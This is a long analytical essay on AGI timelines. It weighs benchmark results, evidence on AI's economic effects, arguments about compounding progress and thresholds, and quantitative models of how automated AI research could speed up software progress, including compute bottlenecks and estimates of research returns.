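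Results on ARC-AGI-3 give some support to Hanson's expectation that AI will progress one skill at a time. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the previous, non-interactive version of the test, but only 7.78 per cent on the new one. The designers meant both tests to measure general reasoning, yet skill at the first hardly carried over to the second. OpenAI's next model solved the new test eight weeks later, which would also fit Hanson's view if the company had trained it on many similar games.

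But the games were unfamiliar to the model, and it learned them in fewer moves than people did. Even if OpenAI had trained it on other games, it gained a way of learning new ones, which is closer to the first view. The index of freelance work also fits that view better, since it covers 23 fields and one general model now does two-fifths of the projects.

For Hanson's conclusion to hold, skills must be separate and AI must also be slow to acquire each one. Every new lawyer has to study law for years, but a developer only has to train a model to do legal work once and can then run as many copies as the available chips allow. If there are a thousand important, separate skills and developers can work on hundreds at a time, they might still reach AGI in a few years. It will take much longer if some skills can be learned only from years of experience inside real organisations.

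### Effects on the economy so far

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review of the evidence by economists at the US Federal Reserve (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds small and somewhat mixed effects on the labour market, with some impact on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. The effect on productivity also appears small. American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but the economists attribute this mostly to causes that predate generative AI. The clearest effects so far come from building AI rather than using it. Investment in data centres has surged, and higher prices for memory chips and software have raised headline inflation.

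The review is weaker evidence about present systems than it seems, because most of its analysis dates from June 2026. The best agent available to most companies at that time could complete fewer than one in five of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, so small effects are about what one would expect.

Small effects would also be compatible with much better models. Carollo and colleagues note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Suppose one worker in ten uses it for a fifth of the job and does that part in half the time:

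10% × 20% × 50% = 1%

The economy could then produce the same output with 1 per cent less work. Over three years, that is a third of a percentage point a year, which economists would struggle to separate from other influences on productivity.

Two of Hanson's readers explain why the use of AI lags behind its abilities, even among programmers. One imagines using AI to rewrite shared software so that it runs three times faster. His colleagues would still have to understand, test and trust the change, and he expects they would probably reject it. The other points out that agents have been clearly useful to many programmers for only about a year, so their employers haven't yet gone through a full round of annual reviews and hiring plans.

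That partly answers Hanson's argument about pay. He says that if AI made programmers much more productive, their total pay (the number of programmers times their wages) should have risen noticeably, and it hasn't. But this prediction assumes that AI helps programmers more than it replaces them, and that demand for software grows enough to employ them all. If AI both helped and replaced programmers, total pay could stay flat while the work changed completely.

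Some disappointing economic results, though, would reflect a real failure of AI agents rather than slow adoption. Such failures are easier to identify in freelance work, because a client can hire an agent for one job without reorganising a company. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, already finds that demand is shifting between kinds of work, and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and take more hours. If agents passed 90 per cent of the index's projects in 2027 but clients were still paying people similar prices for the same projects two years later, the index would have failed to measure something clients need. That would be strong evidence against AGI by 2030 under any definition based on economic work.

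AI companies' revenue should give an earlier warning than productivity statistics, since customers can stop paying within a month. If benchmark scores kept rising through 2027 while revenue stayed flat, the most likely explanation would be that models still lacked abilities that matter in most jobs. Revenue grew at an annual rate of 5.5-fold over the first nine months of 2026, so the plateau that Hanson thinks it has already reached would be too recent to show much.

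## Why steady scientific progress could bring AGI suddenly

AI's small economic effects so far don't rule out AGI within a few years, because steady progress can have little effect for a long time and then a large one suddenly. People who expect this usually reason that science compounds. Each result becomes a tool for finding the next, so researchers learn faster the more they already know.

### How results build on results

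In the simplest version, the number of new results each year is a fixed fraction of all the results so far. If that fraction is 5 per cent, the total doubles about every 14 years.

The historian Derek de Solla Price found roughly this pattern in the growth of science. In *Science Since Babylon* (1961), he counted about 100 scientific journals at the start of the nineteenth century, 1,000 in the middle and 10,000 by 1900, a doubling every 15 years. He didn't think this growth could last, and later wrote that two more tenfold increases in the number of scientists would mean more scientists than people.

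The economist Martin Weitzman suggested a mechanism in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) by which new ideas come from combining old ones. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, 20 make 190 and 100 make 4,950. The number of possible ideas soon exceeds anyone's capacity to try them, so in his model the limit on growth is the work of turning promising combinations into something usable.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), AI scientist Ray Kurzweil argues that computing gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. By his figures, a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, a doubling roughly every 16 months.

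Shane Legg, who took his early forecast partly from Kurzweil, co-wrote a more recent version of the argument, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The paper multiplies three yearly growth rates: 1.5-fold for computing power per dollar, 2.5-fold for spending on hardware and threefold for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is about 11, which the paper rounds down to tenfold growth in effective compute each year. Only the gains in computing power per dollar and algorithmic efficiency come from accumulated knowledge. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year.

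Science as a whole grows much too slowly to bring AGI by 2030. At Price's rate, the stock of results would grow by only a fifth in four years. The compounding argument supports an early date only if the knowledge and resources that matter for AI keep growing far faster than that.

### Crossing a fixed threshold

Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, but it looks sudden to someone waiting for it to reach a fixed level. A technology at one-sixteenth of the required level is only four doublings away, and the last doubling covers half the total distance. If the technology instead improved by a constant amount each year and took ten years to reach one-sixteenth, it would need another 150 years to cover the rest.

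One of Kurzweil's favourite examples, according to Fortune, is the Human Genome Project. Biologists planned to finish it in 15 years, and after seven they had done 1 per cent. Critics called the goal impossible, but seven doublings take 1 per cent past 100. The project declared the sequence complete in 2003, two years early. About 8 per cent of the genome was still missing, mostly repetitive stretches that the methods of the time couldn't read, and biologists did not publish those until 2022. If AGI is defined as doing "every" task, the last few per cent of tasks could also be difficult for a different reason than the rest.

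Nobody knows how far present systems are from the threshold for AGI, but exponential growth makes the arrival date less sensitive to that distance. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AGI would take about 14 months if it needs 16 times today's level, and three years if it needs 1,000 times today's level.

This reasoning also explains why Kurzweil, in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, expects AI to "immediately soar past" human level. Four doublings would take a system from one-sixteenth of human level to human level, and four more would take it to 16 times human level.

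This argument assumes that ability grows in proportion to effective compute, which Genewein and colleagues leave open. If each gain in ability needs several times more compute than the last, exponential growth in compute will produce slow, steady progress in what AI can do, and AGI will not arrive suddenly.

Geoffrey Hinton also said in December 2025 that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and that within a few years it would do software work that takes people a month (Fortune, 2025). But he compares predicting exponential growth to looking into fog, where one can see clearly for a year or two and then not at all (Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*). If a forecaster expects a doubling every seven months and it actually happens every five, her forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year and nearly seven after four years.

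### Jobs with many steps

Progress can also look sudden when a job has many steps and one mistake ruins it. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing is the chance of getting one step right, multiplied by itself once for every step. For a job of 100 steps:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

An improvement in accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent on each step is hard to notice in a short conversation, but it turns an agent that usually fails at long jobs into one that usually succeeds. The next table shows a hypothetical agent whose error rate halves every year.

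| Year | Errors per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 13% |
| 4 | 1% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 78% |

An employer who tried the agent in the second year would have found it useless, but three years later it would finish most jobs. The change could come faster if the agent learned to check its own work. If it caught and corrected nine out of ten mistakes, its reliability on each step would rise immediately from 99 to 99.9 per cent.

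This argument is limited because real mistakes are not independent. GPT-5 always failed at some of the tasks near its time horizon, probably because it lacked an ability they required, so making fewer slips elsewhere would not have helped it complete them.

### Emergent abilities

The arithmetic of many steps also explains much of a dispute about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on one set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then scored well above chance.

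Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent. If only fully correct answers count, its score will rise from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit. When they switched to a metric that gave partial credit, performance on the arithmetic tasks improved smoothly.

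Later work has found jumps that a better metric doesn't remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On some tests, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the metric gave partial credit.

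Some jumps can still be predicted. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues found that extra training on a task allowed smaller models than usual to do that task. From these results, they could sometimes predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would be able to do it without the extra training. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that is about ten months' warning.

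The choice of metric matters less for forecasting AGI than the word "mirage" suggests. Partial credit helps researchers see progress coming, but a bank that needs the whole number can't use an answer with only four of five digits correct. For the bank, AI would still become useful suddenly.

### A missing idea

Third, steady work could have a sudden result if researchers find one idea that makes existing resources much more useful. Astral Codex Ten describes an extreme case, in which a single insight turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into true intelligence, with no gradual progress in between.

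Demis Hassabis holds a milder view. In January 2026 he thought AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs", such as continual learning or better memory, according to Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. Whether he meant one or two makes a large difference to the date. Suppose researchers have a 15 per cent chance each year of finding any particular idea. Their chance of finding it within four years is:

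1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 48%

If AGI needs two such ideas and researchers look for both at once, the chance of finding both within four years is only 23 per cent.

Past algorithmic progress gives some reason to expect smaller steps. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's gains to many incremental changes, not to a few breakthroughs like the Transformer. But those gains mostly let models do the same things with less compute, so they are weaker evidence about how models might gain an ability they don't yet have.

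### Jumps in past technologies

Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts extrapolated 38 trends in the history of technology, such as the size of ships and the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and looked for events that put a trend far ahead of schedule. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly advanced a trend more than another century at the earlier pace would have. Four of them fit well with the ways steady progress can look sudden.

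| Event | Before | After | Why the change was abrupt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Over a week for a message by ship | 98 words in 16 hours | A cable is useless unless it works along its whole length |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | The fastest ocean liners | About four times as fast | Planes had at last gained enough range |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosives up to twice as effective as TNT | About 4,500 times as effective | New physics |
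| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 14 hours from Moscow to New York | About 24 minutes | Rockets had at last gained enough range |

Planes improved gradually. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first plane could already fly about as fast as the best liners of 1909, but it could travel only hundreds of feet. For 16 years, better planes made no difference to the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Then their range reached about 1,600 miles, and the record jumped to reflect all the improvements in speed since 1903. Grace points out that anyone watching rockets as well as planes could have predicted the similar jump in 1957. Sarma and colleagues want AI monitoring that can detect sudden jumps as well as extrapolate trends, and the example of rockets suggests that this requires tracking separate abilities as well as an overall score.

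Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a sudden advance that depended on one missing idea. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to become four times as effective before physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. Building the first bomb after that discovery took more than six years and an enormous industrial project. An equally important idea in AI might take effect sooner, because the data centres already exist.

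Jumps this large are rare, with each trend having one about every thousand years on average, or a 0.4 per cent chance in any four-year period. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose many trends that they or others suspected of having a jump. The two AI trends in the study had no large jump. AlexNet, the network that started the current enthusiasm for deep learning in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a four-year lead over the trend in 2008 stands out. Yet when a chess program beat the world champion in 1997, it felt sudden to the public, because a smooth trend had crossed a threshold that people cared about.

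The low rate is therefore good evidence against relying on a single missing idea, but it has little bearing on thresholds or reliability, through which smooth trends can have abrupt effects. AGI by 2030 also would not require a century's worth of progress at once; for someone whose median estimate is 2050, a twenty-year jump would be enough. Grace found five clear jumps of 10 to 100 years, and 48 less certain ones of at least ten years.

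A jump can also be the start of faster growth. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, physicists had thought that no superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance, could work at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. A new type of material reached that level in 1986, and related ones reached over 90 degrees the next year and about 125 by 1988. Growth can also stall after a jump, as it did after the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. The ship lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for four decades.

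### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known objection to the compounding argument comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they divide growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity was falling in field after field, and that growth had continued only because the number of researchers kept rising. In its most striking example, the computer chip industry needed 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Kurzweil's smooth curve therefore required rapidly growing effort, which we wouldn't expect if each advance simply made the next one easier.

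Research productivity may have fallen partly because the average researcher became less able, and not only because ideas became harder to find. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* cites a 2024 estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that the expansion of American research lowered the average researcher's ability by 37 to 53 per cent, because the most able people tended to go into research first. That would explain a fall in productivity by a factor of about two, far less than the eighteenfold fall in chips.

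The objection applies most directly to the threshold argument, since a trend that depends on hiring will slow when hiring does. The chip figures give a rough idea of how soon this could matter for AI. The number of chip researchers grew eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed 14 per cent more researchers than the last. A sixfold yearly gain in algorithms is about 2.6 doublings. If these get harder as fast as chip doublings did, developers will need about 40 per cent more research effort each year, or four times as much by the end of 2030.

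That is a lot, but OpenAI's staff grew tenfold between 2021 and March 2025. On these assumptions, harder ideas would not stop progress before 2030 unless the workforce grew much more slowly than it has recently. They would affect forecasts for the 2030s much more, unless AI did enough of the research itself. If AGI still needs a breakthrough, harder ideas would also make that breakthrough less likely to come in any given year. They matter less for reliability, because a fairly small number of further improvements can make long jobs feasible. The last errors may be the hardest to remove, though.

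### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

Paul Christiano made a different objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already changes the world a great deal. Many people compete to make AI useful, so they are unlikely to overlook an easy and very valuable improvement for long.

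Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Christiano turned this into a prediction about the economy: world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes about 19 per cent growth a year, so even his gradual version would be far faster than anything in economic history. He still gave about a one-third chance to a more sudden change. AGI could also arrive before either doubling without proving him wrong, because the economy might take years to respond.

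Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long expected a sudden change, replied that a system with nearly all the necessary ideas can have almost none of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was very close to that point but produced no useful power. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers a similar argument from evolution, that humans differ only slightly from other hominids biologically but have achieved vastly more. Christiano answers that evolution did not select for the ability to build power stations, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful at every stage.

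The two men bet publicly on a related question, whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, and he later confirmed that he had lost. But he had also warned readers not to infer much from the result about fields with heavy investment, because few people had been working on automated proofs. A slightly worse version did come first, when Google DeepMind's system reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, a year before the gold.

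Christiano's objection is strongest against the claim that AGI depends on a single missing idea, because a crowded field will usually find a weak form of an idea before the best one. But progress could still cross a threshold suddenly. If ability doubles every four months, a system half as good as AGI will exist only four months before AGI does. His argument is weaker still for long jobs, where a slightly worse system may be nearly useless. An agent that fails at two jobs in three is worth less than a third of a reliable one if someone has to redo the work to find out which jobs it got wrong.

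The ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026 show how short the warning can be. Weaker systems did come first, as Christiano would expect, but the top score then rose from 30 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in less than six weeks.

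## When AI does AI research: the mathematics of feedback

Progress could become much faster if AI systems took over the research that improves them. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, which Good thought would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought that someone would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century, in a passage that the writer Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological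 Singularity*.

"Unquestionably" is too strong, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The next improvement might be so much harder that the better machine's extra ability doesn't make up for it. The machine might also have to wait for experiments that no amount of thinking can speed up.

### The model

Most recent work on this question uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 to describe growth in whole economies:

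growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

- A is the level of AI software. If A doubles, developers need half as much compute for the same result.
- R is research effort, such as the number of researchers of a given ability.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort doubles the growth rate. At λ = 0.5 it raises the growth rate by only 41 per cent, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
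- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent if effort stays the same.
- c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

While people do the research, R depends mainly on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, R depends on A, because software that needs half the compute lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If R rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes:

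growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

If λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. If the ratio equals 1, the software keeps improving at a steady percentage rate. If the ratio is below 1, progress slows down, even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing. In other words, progress accelerates only if each doubling of A takes less than twice as much research as the last.

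Suppose that β is 0.5 and that the first doubling after AI takes over the research lasts 12 months. If λ is 0.6, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, a 7 per cent increase, so the next doubling takes 93 per cent as long.

| λ | λ/β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 11.2 months | 6.4 months | 90 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
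| 0.4 | 0.8 | 12.9 months | 22.4 months | 167 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. They take 7.5 years if λ shifts by 0.1 in one direction and 14 years if it shifts by 0.1 in the other. Twenty doublings take 11 years in the fastest case and 42 in the slowest.

Early on, though, the cases look similar. The first three doublings take 34 months at λ = 0.6 and 39 months at λ = 0.4, a difference that luck could hide. A company could automate all its research and still not know for years whether progress would accelerate or slow down.

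The ratio also determines only the direction of the change, not its size. With λ = 1 and β = 0.83, the ratio is again 1.2, but ten doublings take 75 months instead of 90. Past data mostly show the ratio rather than λ and β separately, so even a perfect estimate of the ratio would leave the speed of an explosion uncertain.

### Estimating the ratio

Researchers can estimate λ/β from the years when people did the research. If software improved at a steady rate while effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. That implies:

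λ/β = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give the figures for OpenAI after the launch of ChatGPT. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithms improved about threefold. Ho and Whitfill count compute as two-thirds of research effort, because they estimate that it takes about two-thirds of the research budget. Converting the yearly multiples to natural logarithms gives:

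1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Other estimates use different measures. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studied several kinds of software, including the chess program Stockfish. Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by the number of published papers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen.

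| Software | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| AI at a fixed level of performance (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.5 |
| Image recognition (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the chess estimate, which has the best data, is below it. Erdil and colleagues also warn that dividing one growth rate by another, as the OpenAI calculation does, probably overstated the returns to chess research by a lot.

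Other errors could make the estimates too low. Counting only a company's own staff and chips leaves out academic researchers, whose numbers and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including them would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise the ratio. Counting only papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which most current language models use and which owe much to work on image recognition.

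The rate of algorithmic progress matters most, and it is very uncertain. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, which is Epoch AI's more recent estimate, the OpenAI ratio rises from 0.96 to about 1.6. But research effort has probably sped up too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

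Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed this kind of evidence in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They first estimated a ratio between 1 and 4, after allowing for new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power each year and may have found the easy improvements at each new scale. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, uses a default of 1.25 for software but allows much higher and lower values. None of these estimates is precise enough to establish whether an explosion or a slowdown would follow.

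### While people still do part of the research

The simple model starts when AI can do all the research. Until then, the work that people still do limits the speed. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI takes over steps that used to fill 80 of them. Even if AI does those steps instantly, the other 20 days remain:

1 / (1 − 0.80) = 5

Automating 80 per cent of sequential work can make it at most five times faster, because the other 20 per cent still takes as long as before. If AI does its share ten times faster instead of instantly, a 100-day project takes 28 days, a 3.6-fold speedup. Automating 95 per cent raises the limit to 20-fold and 99 per cent to 100-fold, so most of the possible speedup comes from automating the last few per cent of the work.

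The limit is looser if more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another. For example, a team might test twenty variants of an idea because nobody has time to work out which is best. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one kind of work can replace another, unlimited AI labour on 80 per cent of tasks could raise research output about 60-fold.

Tadepalli objects that the simple model treats any researcher as equivalent to some number of weaker ones. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, an explosion therefore requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and its running costs to fall fast enough for it to supply labour for all of them.

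The first condition looks easier to meet. Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the task lengths in METR's test, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work people still do. That is more than three times as fast as an explosion requires. The second condition depends on the ratio of 1.07 in the table above, which only just passes.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The share rises from zero, in the fifth of simulations where AI's efficiency improves most slowly, to 85 per cent in the fifth where it improves fastest.

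The 60 per cent figure is doubtful because METR chose its tasks to measure models, not to represent the work a researcher does in a year. If real research contains a larger share of long tasks than METR's test does, each doubling of the horizon automates less of that research.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the work. They calculate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, those 4.5 points must roughly double research productivity, a gain of about 15 per cent per point. They estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, so 4.5 points raise productivity by only about half.

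By this calculation, AI was speeding up research in September 2026, but not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and think the effect of each point has been growing. They also did the calculation two months before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

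Even if AI did all the thinking, it would still need chips to test its ideas. A standard formula in economics shows how much this matters. Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the amount of thinking, and set both to 1 today:

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. When it is negative, each input needs the other. If a company adds unlimited thinking but no chips, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and R can rise only to (½)^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2, that is 2⁵, or 32. Davidson gets the same answer, about 30, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*

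| ρ | Most that unlimited thinking can multiply research effort |
| --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −1 | 2 times |

According to Tadepalli, economic models of AI usually assume values equivalent to a ρ between about −1 and −0.5. With those values, the formula implies that adding a very large number of AI researchers would make research only two to four times as productive. But the values come from data on how machines replace workers across the whole economy, which may be a poor guide to AI research.

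Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how easily thinking can replace compute at AI companies. In their main model, it does so easily, and a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion. In their second model, researchers must test ideas on AI systems nearly as large as the biggest ones, and those tests keep growing. Thinking then hardly replaces compute, and adding AI researchers without more chips would achieve very little. The data on wages and research compute are too limited to show which model is right.

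The history of AI gives some reason to doubt a tight limit. The amount of compute per researcher has changed by many orders of magnitude, and if compute and researchers could hardly replace each other, one of them should have become almost worthless by now. The argument is weaker if the scarce input is experiments near the largest scale rather than compute in general, because the number of such experiments has changed much less.

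Ho and Whitfill also consider a middle case, ρ = 0, in which more thinking can raise research effort without limit, but doubling the thinking less than doubles the effort. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, doubling thinking alone raises effort by only 26 per cent. This divides λ/β by three, which lowers even their estimate for language models from 1.9 to about 0.6. Research in other fields depends less on equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses American figures in which labour makes up about 70 per cent of research spending, so in the same middle case the ratio would fall by less than a third.

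### Ways round the shortage of chips

Forethought argues that AI researchers could make better use of their experiments by finding bugs before a run starts, testing the most promising ideas first and stopping each run as soon as the answer is clear. Suppose that only one experiment in ten now teaches researchers anything. Perfect selection would then help as much as having ten times as many chips, but a company could make that gain only once.

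Researchers can also learn from small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. As algorithms improve, an experiment that once needed a data centre might run on a laptop, so a fixed number of chips could run more experiments every year.

This second argument works only if a useful experiment needs a model with a certain level of ability, such as that of GPT-3. If a useful experiment instead has to use a certain share of the company's chips, because some ideas work only at the largest scale, then better algorithms make each experiment more capable but don't let the company run more of them. Whitfill and Wu's two models disagree for a similar reason. Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the matter by giving researchers randomly sized compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

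Training takes time as well as chips. If each new generation of AI takes months to train, the AIs doing the research must wait for their successors, however fast they think. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a thirtyfold gain, for example, they could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Long training runs would therefore mostly delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

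In practice, companies would also keep buying chips. In the formula above, the ceiling on research effort rises in proportion to computing power. If unlimited thinking could make research four times as productive with today's chips, and the supply of chips grew 2.5-fold in a year, the ceiling would rise to ten times today's effort. Revenue from better AI also pays for more chips, but factories and power stations take years to build, so this feedback loop is slower than the software one.

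Any speedup in progress could still be brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be best at improving the parts of its own software that a computer can easily test, and some of those parts have little room left for improvement. A program that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast on that chip. Once AI had made these gains, the pace would depend on the parts it was worse at improving.

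### Weak links in the wider economy

Jones, who devised the equation, has since extended this reasoning to the whole economy. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a working paper from 23 November, describes production as a chain of tasks that can't easily replace one another. Total output depends mostly on the scarcest tasks, which the paper calls weak links. Research has weak links too. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

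In the March draft of the paper, Jones and Tonetti estimated how much past growth came from machines taking over new tasks. By their estimate, American productivity would have grown 87 per cent less between 1950 and 2023 if businesses had automated no new tasks, even if their existing machines had kept improving.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations include the feedback from automated research, yet growth accelerates slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, the economy grows by only 2.5 per cent a year in 2075. If AI makes every industry progress like the computer industry, incomes become infinite in the model, but not until around 2060. They marked the draft's numbers as preliminary.

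These dates depend on how fast automation spreads, which Jones and Tonetti infer from the past. They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks American industries had automated and when, a step they call heroic. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of the reasoning but expects automation far sooner, and predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario the post attributes to Jones.

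Slow economic growth would also be compatible with early AGI, because weak links can delay AGI only where they hold up AI research.

### What the feedback means for the date

The simple model describes the time between two dates, when AI can first do AI research without people and when that automated research leads to AGI. A forecaster has to supply the first date. AGI that matches people at every cognitive task would by definition be able to do AI research, so it can't arrive before the first date. If AI can't do all the research until 2032, no value of λ/β will produce that kind of AGI by 2030. Legg's minimal AGI could come earlier, because most people can't do AI research.

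Feedback brings the first date forward somewhat, because partly automated research is already faster. But its effect is much larger after full automation, when human work no longer limits the pace of research.

How long the second stage takes depends heavily on how fast research is going when it begins. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats the initial speedup as a separate parameter from the returns to research. Eth and Davidson guessed that automation might cut the time software takes to double from about six months to one or two months. Suppose AGI needs a thousandfold improvement after AI takes over the research, and β is again 0.5.

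| First doubling after automation | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 7.5 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 6 months | 45 months | 60 months | 84 months |

If AI took over the research at the end of 2028, AGI would arrive by early 2030 in every case in the top row, including the one in which progress is slowing down. In the bottom row, where automation brings no initial speedup, AGI would arrive between 2032 and 2035. For a forecast to 2030, the initial speedup matters more than whether λ/β is slightly above or below 1. The shortage of chips for experiments matters mainly because it could keep that speedup small.

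According to Lifland and colleagues, a separate toy model by Davidson puts superintelligence about a year away if software feedback is strong enough to be explosive. Like the table, the model assumes that better software improves the abilities that matter. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad ones it needs for the rest of the economy, and the narrow ones could improve rapidly without the broad ones. In that case, AGI that can do every office job would not arrive until AI had also gained any necessary skills that it can learn only from years of real experience.

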